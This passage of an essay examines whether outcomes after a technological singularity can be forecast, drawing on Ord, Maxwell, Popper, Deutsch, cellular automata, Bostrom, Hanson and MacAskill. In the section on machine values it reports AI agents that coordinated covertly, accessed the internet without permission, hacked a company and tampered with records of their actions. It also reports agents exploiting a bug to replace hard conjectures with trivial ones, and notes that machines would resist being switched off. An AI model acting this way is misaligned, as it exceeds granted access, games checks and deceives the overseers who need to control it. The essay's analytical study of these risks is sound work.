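Suppose that x measures the level of technology. In Ord's equation, r measures how strongly progress feeds back into itself. If r is 1, the equation is dx/dt = kx and growth is exponential. If r is 2, it is

dx/dt = kx²

The reciprocal 1/x then falls at the constant rate k, along a straight line that starts at 1/x₀, where x₀ is the starting level. When 1/x hits zero, x is infinite. The solution is

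x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

and it becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, this happens at t = 50.

As Ord suggested, the infinity at t = 50 is a sign that the model has broken down, so it shouldn't be mistaken for Vinge's wall. The formula still gives values after t = 50, but at t = 60 x is −5, which can't be a level of technology. A forecaster who was relying on the formula needs a better model.

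In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted almost the same equation to two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the growth rate peaked later in the 1960s, and on that day the population was a little over 8 billion. Better forecasts were already available. In 1958 the United Nations had projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion.

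Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in the 1998 exchange, recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko thought Moore's law was no more of a law than that doubling had been.

Gregory Benford, who is a physicist as well as a novelist, made the general point in the same exchange. Any singularity goes away if one adds a simple resistive term to the equation, he wrote, and in reality there always is one, because nothing works perfectly. The usual way to add one is

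dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/K)

where K is a ceiling. The factor in brackets is close to 1 while x is small and shrinks to zero as x approaches K. The table uses x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and a ceiling of 100.

| t | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² | dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 19 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | 28 |
| 55 | 3.0 | no meaningful value | 99.8 |

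With the ceiling, the transition is the hardest period to forecast. A forecaster who knows k only to within 5% can predict only that x will be between 13 and 83 at t = 50. By t = 60, x will be almost exactly 100 whichever value of k is right. So the aftermath of even a very abrupt change can be easier to predict than the middle of it.

Unlike that forecaster, a real one might not know the ceiling, and early data would hardly help her find it. At t = 25, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is less than 2% below the curve with no ceiling, and few people would claim to measure the level of technology that accurately. Adding Benford's term therefore removes the infinity but doesn't let anyone predict how far growth will go. A forecaster has to look to physics for that. Benford himself was confident that those who passed through the singularity still wouldn't travel faster than light, and that they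 would have to deal with the rest of humanity if they wanted physical power.

Hanson doubted that there would be a runaway. In the usual story, an engineer makes herself 1% smarter, then uses her extra intelligence to make the next 1% improvement sooner, and so on. Her intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time only if each improvement is as hard as the last, but Hanson expected engineers to make the easy improvements first. If the difficulty rises in proportion to x, the right-hand side of the equation becomes kx²/x, or kx, and growth is only exponential. If the difficulty rises faster, growth is slower than exponential.

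He gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so each extra year of schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but the gains shrink over time. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had also become harder to design.

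The last example is weaker than it looks because those engineers had better tools but not faster brains, which is the point Yudkowsky made when he criticised Kurzweil's chart. Hanson also doesn't object to rapid growth itself, since his own growth modes imply an economy that doubles in weeks. He and his opponents disagree about how strongly progress feeds back into itself. That strength can be expressed as an exponent, and people can look for evidence about its size.

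### Maxwell's singular points

The second argument depends only on small causes having large effects, not on runaway growth. In his 1873 *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, Maxwell called a system stable if an infinitely small change now makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. Human measurements are never exact, so nobody can predict what an unstable system will do.

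Maxwell called the places where this happens "singular points". His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, the spark that starts a forest fire, and the "little word which sets the world a fighting". He thought every existence above a certain rank has such points, and "the higher the rank, the more of them". He was comparing people with simpler organisms, but his rule suggests that a world run by superhuman minds would have more singular points than ours. The rule would also fit Wood's account of the singularity, which borrows Maxwell's watershed.

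Maxwell also saw limits to his argument. Singular points are isolated, he wrote, and make up no appreciable fraction of a life. He thought people could often predict human conduct, either by treating a crowd statistically or by knowing one person of settled character well. He also described how chemists dealt with gun-cotton, an explosive that sometimes went off by itself. They looked for a kind that had never exploded under given conditions, even with small irregularities in how people made and stored it, and put less effort into predicting when it would explode. Building something predictable can be easier than predicting the behavior of something already built, although the chemists could accept losing a few samples in the process.

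Better measurements don't extend predictions of an unstable system by much. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only 6.9/λ to the prediction horizon given by the formula, which is the time the error takes to double about ten times. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the gain is about 20 days. Real forecasters would gain less, because errors on the smallest scales grow fastest. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

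Fast minds would shorten the prediction horizon. If errors in forecasting human affairs double every year, a forecaster with information a thousand times more accurate can predict about ten years further ahead. If minds that run a million times faster take over those affairs, and nothing else changes, errors will double every 32 seconds, and the same improvement will add just over five minutes. This is probably the best argument for a prediction horizon that doesn't depend on how clever the new minds are.

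But it is an argument about details. Weather can be forecast only two weeks ahead, yet people make successful forecasts of climate, the average and range of weather over many years. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, climate modellers at NASA predicted that its haze would cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius by late 1992, and it did. They could not have said whether it would rain in New York on any particular day of that year. Their forecast depended on how much sunlight the haze would reflect, so errors about the winds on a particular day didn't matter much.

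The comparison with climate works only if something like the Earth's energy balance constrains the outcome regardless of the details. Physical limits would constrain some outcomes after the singularity, such as how fast anyone can travel, but it is less obvious what would constrain whether humans survive. Climate scientists themselves worry about tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. Near a tipping point, a small cause can change the climate and not just the weather.

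Maxwell also thought that "all great results produced by human endeavour" depend on taking advantage of singular points, where a small push changes the result. A walker who wanders onto a watershed might end up in either valley, but one who knows where the watershed is and wants to reach the northern valley will step north. An agent that can find the right place to push therefore needs very little force to get what it wants. Instability would then make the result depend more on the agent's goals than on chance. People who knew those goals could predict the result, though probably not where the push would come.

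### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper's target was Marxism. He used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws which allow people to predict its course, and for years he thought he had shown only that this was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced a refutation. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out its five steps, which amount to this:

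1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history that would serve as a basis for such predictions.
5. So the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's defence of it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this wasn't a logical proof. He said he had a separate proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published that proof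 in *The Open Universe* in 1982.

If Popper is right, a superintelligence couldn't predict its own discoveries either. His argument doesn't depend on one mind being more intelligent than another, and it would have been just as sound in 1750 as it is now, so it can't by itself show that the singularity poses a special barrier to prediction. It does imply that the future gets harder to foresee as new knowledge matters more. Since there would presumably be a great deal of new knowledge each year after a singularity, the argument supports the mild claim.

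In the same preface, Popper wrote that his argument doesn't refute every kind of social prediction, since economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. It refutes the prediction of history only "to the extent to which" the growth of knowledge may influence history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that most scientific predictions are conditional (if X happens, Y will happen), whereas Popper called an unconditional forecast a prophecy. He thought long-term prophecies were possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is like that, but human society isn't, so nobody can predict revolutions in the same way.

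He also warned against confusing laws with trends. A trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it. This is more of a problem for Kurzweil, who extends trends to 2045, than for someone who makes the conditional forecast that a machine with a certain goal would seek the means to achieve it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then we don't know any of it, but this doesn't tell us how much of it there will be. A professor could just as well argue that his students will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true by definition, but it doesn't show that there are any exam questions the students can't answer.

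That is logically correct but of little help to forecasters. The article concedes that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and that we have no reason to think we are different. A more useful objection, which the article mentions but doesn't pursue, is that people can foresee a discovery in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, when engineers still had to work out much of what they needed to know.

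The same distinction limits the result about predictors, since someone can predict when an answer will arrive without predicting the answer itself. A mathematician may be sure that her computer will have found the ten-trillionth digit of π by Friday, although she can't say what the digit will be.

The third step also has a gap. Knowledge can influence history without influencing every feature of it. In the example of the 1,024 futures, new discoveries might determine which one happens, but if humans survive in all but ten, survival is still likely.

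But a discovery can also change the list. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could keep shining. He knew of no energy source that could power it for more than some tens of millions of years, so he concluded that people could not enjoy its light for many million years longer. The Sun has about five billion years left, because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had thought of at the time. Kelvin was one of the best physicists of his day and his forecast was very broad, yet a single unknown fact made it wrong. He did add that it would hold unless there were sources of heat "now unknown to us", which made it a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed.

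### Deutsch's version

The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and "prophecy" for attempts to know what nobody can know yet. The future of civilisation depends on knowledge that people haven't created yet, so in his view we can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. For example, people in 1900 couldn't have estimated the probability of nuclear power or the internet because they hadn't thought of either.

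Deutsch poses a more serious challenge to forecasters than Popper does. Nielsen's test is whether anyone can justify giving unequal probabilities to the possibilities, and Deutsch denies that we know what the possibilities are. A consistent defender of the strong claim has to hold that no probabilities are justified, and Deutsch's position is one of the few that fit this requirement.

A forecaster can partly get around the problem by choosing classes of outcome that cover every possibility. Either some humans will be alive in 2200 or none will, and no discovery can add a third possibility (though one might make it hard to say who counts as human). So Deutsch is wrong if he means that nobody can ever list the outcomes. Assigning probabilities is harder, because most of the ways humans might survive or die out could involve things we haven't thought of, as with Kelvin's Sun.

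In an online argument about Deutsch's view, a critic used the Kasparov example to argue that we might know that an AI will save or destroy us without knowing how. A defender of Deutsch first replied that chess programs don't create new knowledge, then accepted that human players do. His better reply was that people can predict new knowledge in small amounts and in familiar areas. A novelist can predict that she will finish her book before she has worked out the whole plot, because writing novels is a well-known activity. People can predict less about the results of a process when they know less about how it works.

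The critic answered that novelists do sometimes abandon books, or find that a book has changed genre halfway through. But he could still predict that his favourite fantasy writer's next novel would sell well and be better than anything he could write himself.

Their underlying disagreement was about whether a superintelligence would be more like a novelist writing her tenth book or like the whole of science since 1900. The Kasparov example is persuasive if the machine has a definite goal and the means to reach it, since its discoveries would then mostly change how it gets there. The example is much less persuasive if the machine's goals might change as it learns, or if many machines and people with different goals are making discoveries and reacting to each other's.

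The same defender reported that Deutsch doesn't expect AI to improve itself explosively. On this view, human minds are already universal, meaning that they can think of any idea that any mind can, so a machine could be faster but not better in kind. The critic thought that speed would be enough to worry about. Deutsch's position is nearly the reverse of Vinge's, because it holds that nothing would be beyond human understanding but that neither humans nor machines could predict the future. Yet denying that an explosion will happen is itself a forecast about a world full of undiscovered knowledge. Deutsch can call it a prediction rather than a prophecy because it follows from an explanation of how minds work, but then anyone else with a good explanation can make forecasts about that world too.

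### Programs without shortcuts

Popper mentioned calculating machines in his proof, and mathematicians have established stricter limits on predicting those. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. It states that for any property of this kind that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "yes" at some point, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

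The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that print "yes". To find out whether a program P ever stops, she could write a new program that silently runs P and prints "yes" if P finishes. Since this program prints "yes" only if P stops, the detector would show whether P stops. This would work for every P, which Turing proved impossible, so the detector can't exist.

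The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Programmers prove things about particular programs every day. For example, a two-line program that prints "no" and stops will never print "yes". A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can also be useful, since a cautious engineer could refuse to run any program that gets that answer. The theorem also places no time limit on the program. Anyone with a computer can find out whether a program will print "yes" within its first billion steps by running it for that many steps.

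Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, has argued that running a process may be the only way to find out what it will do. Some processes have shortcuts. For example, a formula can give the value of a bank deposit after a thousand years at 2% interest, so nobody needs to work through each year. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as going through them all. He thinks such processes are common in nature. *Prediction* goes further and reports a proof that a dynamical system picked at random is almost certain to be irreducible.

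If the world after the singularity is like that, even a perfect model would be useless for forecasting, because running it would take at least as long as waiting for the events themselves.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how much irreducibility matters to someone who doesn't need every detail. They used cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of black or white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 that the physicists knew had been proven irreducible.

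To coarse-grain a rule, they grouped the cells into blocks of, say, three and gave each possible block a single colour. They then looked for a second rule that would update the colours of the blocks. For every starting row, running the original rule for three steps and then colouring the blocks had to give exactly the same result as colouring the blocks first and then running the second rule for one step.

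Rule 146 is the best example. It looks random and may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black if all three cells were black, and white otherwise. Viewed every three steps, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. This is because three black cells in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. Long black stretches therefore shrink by two cells per step. A stretch of 30 black cells with white cells on either side will disappear after 15 steps, which we can predict without simulating the rest of the row. A small change to the starting row can spread without limit through the individual cells, but if it leaves the starting colours of the blocks unchanged, their later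 colours will be unchanged too.

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports coarse-graining 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. The paper leaves open whether the attempts on these rules failed for some deep reason or because the computers were too slow.

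The search gets harder very quickly as the blocks get larger. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to colour blocks of seven cells, and trying them all for one pair of rules would take about 10²⁸ years at a thousand per second. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) abandoned a colouring as soon as part of it led to a contradiction, which let them search blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between the 256 rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but still found none for the same 16 rules.

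The figure of 240 overstates how many rules become predictable, because coarse-graining a rule doesn't always make it predictable. Sometimes the new rule is as complicated as the old one. With blocks of six, for instance, one version of rule 110 has 63 colours, where keeping every detail would take 64. Another version is perfectly predictable but keeps almost no detail. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so one can colour that block black and every other block white, and correctly forecast that everything will be white after the first step. This forecast excludes a possibility, as Nielsen suggested forecasters should, but with classes this lopsided, a forecaster can look good without telling anyone much.

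Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for less trivial cases in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They describe a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton, so no general method can predict it in detail. Its inventors had left parts of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in by letting cells keep their colour. They then grouped the cells into blocks of two and got a four-colour version in which nothing ever changes. This version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

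They also suspected that nearly every automaton becomes simpler on a large enough scale. With two colours and blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules passed their test. Among arbitrary four-colour automata, which have one colour for each possible block, only about one in 16 million did. They attributed the difference to the short rule that still governs the blocks, however large they are, and makes them far more orderly than a random system. They couldn't prove this, but their simulations supported it.

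These results show that people can sometimes predict something worth knowing even when nobody can shortcut the details, but not that people can predict what they want to know about the singularity. Israeli and Goldenfeld could use any colouring that worked, whereas someone who asks whether humans will survive has already fixed which outcomes the prediction must distinguish. Rule 184, which they studied, is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves forward if the space ahead is empty. If one counts only the cars in each pair of cells, the model still shows where the road is empty, where traffic is flowing and where it is jammed, but it no longer shows which car is which.

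## What can be forecast about the world afterwards

Critics of the strong claim have tried to forecast the features of the world that people care about. Most of their forecasts start from the limits on what any mind can do, the goals of the most powerful minds, the means that nearly every goal requires, or the effects of competition.

### What no mind can do

In the 1998 exchange, Nielsen argued mainly that people can learn what a future technology won't do without being able to describe it. His first example was special relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Faster-than-light signals are therefore very probably impossible.

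This limit affects politics as well as engineering. In a civilisation 100 light years across, a question sent from one end to the other takes at least 200 years to get an answer. No central government could manage a crisis at the edge, whatever kind of minds live there.

Nielsen's next example shows that new limits can come out of old physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two. Whatever a machine does to 0 and to 1 separately, it must do the same to each part of a combination. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Leaving out numerical factors, it must then turn 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two copies of 0 + 1 would be

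(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

which is a different state. So a machine that copies 0 and 1 correctly fails on their combinations, and no superintelligence will build one that doesn't.

He also used an example from computer science called the Succinct Circuit Value problem. A computer can easily work out the output of an electronic circuit by going through the components one at a time. In the succinct version, it gets only a compact description of the circuit, and a few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with 10³⁰ components. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this version efficiently in every case. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covered quantum computers, which seems to have been a slip. Most experts expected quantum computers to have the same limit, but nobody had proved it.

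A forecast based on a limit fails if the limit isn't real. When Benford predicted that nobody would travel faster than light, Vinge replied that some supposedly immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part". The risk is greatest for limits that people believe in without proof. Many computer scientists have relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that certain logic puzzles will always take exponentially long to solve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists candidate refutations of that hypothesis among the recent work of AI systems.

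A real limit can also be too loose to be useful. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre can't erase more than about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. This limit applies to every computer anyone will ever build, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what the data centre will achieve. Genewein and colleagues compiled a table of such limits and concluded that they aren't enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

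A superintelligence probably won't play provably perfect chess, because no computer will search every possible game. This won't help its opponents, since programs that use good approximations already beat every human player. A theorem showing that even a good approximation is out of reach would be more useful for forecasting, but theorists know much less about limits of that kind.

Nielsen conceded that his limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. He had shown that the strong claim is false when taken literally, but his limits aren't enough to forecast whether humans will survive.

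### Whose values?

In the same exchange, Bostrom made a much bolder prediction, that the world would settle into one of a few end states. He called it the track hypothesis, because once events are on the track to one of these states, they continue until they reach it. He reasoned that a superintelligence's technology would let it make the world conform to its values. It would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, arrange the matter within its reach into whatever structures contain the most of what it values.

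His deliberately silly example was a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. As in other cases of Vingean uncertainty, someone who knew this purpose could predict the benches without knowing anything about the factories that would make them.

Bostrom expected people to build the first superintelligence or even to become it. The plausible end states would then be the ones that influential people wanted at the time. On this argument, a forecaster only has to work out what values those people will have. Suppose she is 70% sure that the winning values will guarantee human survival and 30% sure that they will rule it out. She should then put the chance of survival at 70%. To improve that estimate, she would have to learn more about the machine's makers.

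The argument assumes that the machine's values won't change. Bostrom thought they wouldn't, because a superintelligence needn't share the human tendency to rebel and look for a worthier cause. A machine whose goal is more park benches can predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer benches, so it has a reason to keep that goal. This is convincing for a machine with one definite goal, but less so for one with several vague, conflicting goals, which might have to revise some of them to make a decision.

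A forecaster would also have to find out who will decide what the machine is for. It might be a company's chief executive, its engineers, its government or its customers, and they want different things. Bostrom admitted that even if the forecaster knew the goal was "as much pleasure as possible", it might be hard to compute which physical structures would contain the most pleasure.

The bigger problem is that the machine might have values nobody intended. In 1998 Bostrom thought this would take a serious mistake. Developers now train AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their goals into the code, and the systems sometimes do things nobody asked for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately.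 Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

Genewein and colleagues attribute such incidents to how developers set the tasks. Developers give a group of agents a goal, a lot of computing power and an automated judge that can recognise only the behaviour its designers anticipated. The incidents suggest that unintended behaviour can come from an ordinary way of building AI, not only from a rare blunder, but they don't prove that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

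Unintended values may also be hard to spot. In another experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, researchers had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Many others copied the trick, while some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Someone who had watched the agents only while the problems were easy would have had little basis for predicting which would cheat and which would protest. Under the track hypothesis, forecasters have to make a similar prediction about a superintelligence before it has had the power to reveal its values.

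Bostrom soon sounded less sure. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), he wrote that "we as yet understand so little" about the consequences of such machines, and recommended an open mind.

### Means that almost any goal requires

A forecaster might predict some of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its goals. A machine needs matter and energy whether its goal is to make park benches, cure diseases or fill the universe with pleasure. It is also unlikely to achieve any of these goals if someone switches it off. Agents with very different final goals would therefore seek many of the same means, an idea Bostrom later named instrumental convergence.

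His 1998 forecast of space colonisation fits the idea well. He predicted with reasonable confidence that the superintelligence produced by the singularity would start a wave of colonisation, spreading through space as a sphere that grows at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age of more than 13 billion years.

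The Sun emits enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that less than a minute of its output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, roughly one for every galaxy that anyone could still reach. Each probe would have to carry enough information and machinery to start building when it arrived, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

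The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if colonisation is so easy, nobody from elsewhere has done it. Vinge had suggested that civilisations past their singularities are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, because his forecast implies that we would notice what they did to the stars. Vinge's explanation also has to hold for every such civilisation, since a single one that saw energy and matter as we do could fill the galaxy. In his reply, Vinge partly conceded, writing that if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, that would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

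The empty sky is also a problem for Bostrom's view. Suppose that ten civilisations in our galaxy had gone through a singularity long enough ago to reach us, and that each had an independent 90% chance of expanding. The chance that none expanded would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. So either such civilisations are extremely rare, or they are less likely to expand than Bostrom thought. We can't determine which from the sky alone, especially as nobody would be here to observe it if an expanding civilisation had taken the Earth apart long ago.

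Instrumental convergence is a thesis about what would be useful to an agent, and an agent may not want everything that is useful. A machine with a modest goal, such as keeping one building at 20 °C, would gain almost nothing from a second star. A machine might also care about how it achieves its goal, and leave inhabited planets alone for that reason. Nielsen observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. Vinge found this plausible and imagined superintelligences moving to the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He added that, unfortunately, "second and third rate superhumans" might still be left behind with us.

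The forecast of expansion needs much weaker assumptions about each agent when there are many of them. If each of 500 independent agents has only a 1% chance of wanting to spread through space, the chance that at least one will want to is over 99%. But a forecaster can be confident that some agent will collect the Sun's energy without knowing what will happen to the people who were already using some of it.

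### What competition predicts

Bostrom suspected there might not be many independent agents after the singularity. If there were, he thought economics would predict some of their behaviour. Hanson has done the most to work out these predictions.

Suppose a machine can do an office worker's job, a copy costs $2 an hour to run, and employers pay $50 an hour for the work. Anyone who runs another copy makes $48 an hour, so people will keep adding copies until the wage for that job, including for humans, falls to about $2 an hour. Hanson reached this kind of conclusion without knowing what goals the machines would have or what they would invent. He also expected people who owned land or shares in the right businesses to become very rich, because the economy would be growing so fast.

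This forecast assumes that anyone may copy the machines. A company with a monopoly would run fewer copies and keep the price of their work high, and a government could tax each copy or limit their number. The forecast that human owners would benefit also assumes that the machines, or whoever controls them, would continue to respect property rights. Economists can usually take that for granted, but whether it would remain true after the singularity is one of the things people most want to know.

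Forecasters can also use competition to predict which goals will become common. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources every month, while the other spends part of its income on art and doubles every two months. After two years the first group has 2²⁴ times its original resources and the second has 2¹², so the first is about 4,000 times larger. A forecaster who did not know what most machines wanted at the start could still predict that those that cared about growth would end up with most of the resources.

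Genewein and colleagues cite a similar argument about states. States that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence, regardless of the effect on human welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the same pressure would reward the countries and companies that take the most shortcuts on safety.

But selection requires time, several competitors, and nobody able to stop it. A world government that taxed growth heavily, or one agent that defeated all the others, would end it, and the forecast would then depend on the values of that government or agent.

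### One winner or many?

Bostrom's tracks and Hanson's markets are therefore forecasts for different worlds. Whether a small lead can grow into complete dominance depends partly on how strongly progress feeds back into itself. In Ord's model with r = 2, the leader's capability is 1/(1 − t). Suppose a rival follows the same curve 0.01 units of time behind.

| Time | Leader's capability | Leader's advantage over the rival |
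|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 times |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11 times |

With ordinary exponential growth, the advantage would stay at the same ratio forever. How far the advantage gets depends on where growth stops.

Chan and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity for three areas of AI research. Values above 1 mean that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, and the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. If these values held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates are based on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration. Rivals can also copy or steal a leader's discoveries, which the table does not take into account.

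We can't settle the question by counting machines either. In 2003 Bostrom pointed out that programs are easy to copy, so many AIs might exist shortly after the first one. If a million copies all want the same thing, they count as a single winner under the track hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues can imagine either huge collectives of nearly identical agents that share what they learn or a market of very different specialists, and they don't say which is more likely.

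### Ignorance or a choice?

Disagreement about humanity's fate is even wider. Chan and colleagues mention new cures among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and human extinction as the most extreme possible result of losing control. Both are physically possible, and a machine could use the same energy for either.

Part of this uncertainty is about facts that people don't know yet and can't choose, such as how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself and whether a star system is easier to attack than to defend.

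Other parts depend on decisions that people haven't made, such as who may use the most capable systems and what goals developers try to give them. Such decisions can still be predicted, as when Nielsen's forecasters favoured Clinton before Americans voted in 1996. But the person making the decision needs a different kind of forecast. A president considering a treaty to share power over AI needs to know what will happen if she signs it and what will happen if she doesn't, rather than how likely she is to sign. For that purpose, Bostrom's forecast about a world with a single winner and Hanson's about a world with many could both be right.

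Calling the outcome a choice assumes that somebody can choose it. The companies in a race might all prefer to go slower, but not dare to. A developer who can't reliably give a machine the goals she intends hasn't chosen its goals, however carefully she wrote them down. Better training methods would let developers decide some of what is now unknown.

Not knowing who will reach superintelligence first can even make a good decision easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China each agree in advance to share the benefits if they win. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20%, because the first fifth of that enormous wealth is worth far more to it than the last. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share, so the time to make the deal is while nobody can predict the winner.

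### Forecasting problems instead of events

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress. They predict kinds of problem, which they call grand challenges, but don't try to predict which inventions will arrive or in what order.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because AI programs were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. In its model, a century of technological progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. The paper raises this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold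 in the decade after it matches human effort.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates such a decade by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think at their normal speed, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. We can forecast from this, without naming any invention, that governments will have to make more decisions that are hard to reverse, with less time for each.

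The challenges on their list include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and damage to people's ability to reason together. Several rest on the kinds of argument Bostrom and Hanson made. The item on space depends on energy and matter being useful to nearly everyone, and the item on competitive pressure depends on selection.

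Another item, value lock-in, is close to the track hypothesis. Regimes have usually changed because their supporters changed their minds or died. A regime whose officials and soldiers were AI systems could copy its values exactly, perhaps for a very long time. The world after a lock-in might then be easier to predict than the decade before it, because the regime's values would stay the same for centuries.

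Some entries on the list are so broad that they can hardly be wrong. "There will be new weapons" would have been right in almost any century. The more useful entries give a mechanism. Chan and colleagues, who include a Forethought researcher, sort the dangers into three classes: change that outpaces society, loss of control over AI, and the erosion of checks on power. As an example of the first, they note that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. This implies that viruses would get ahead of vaccines, a prediction specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

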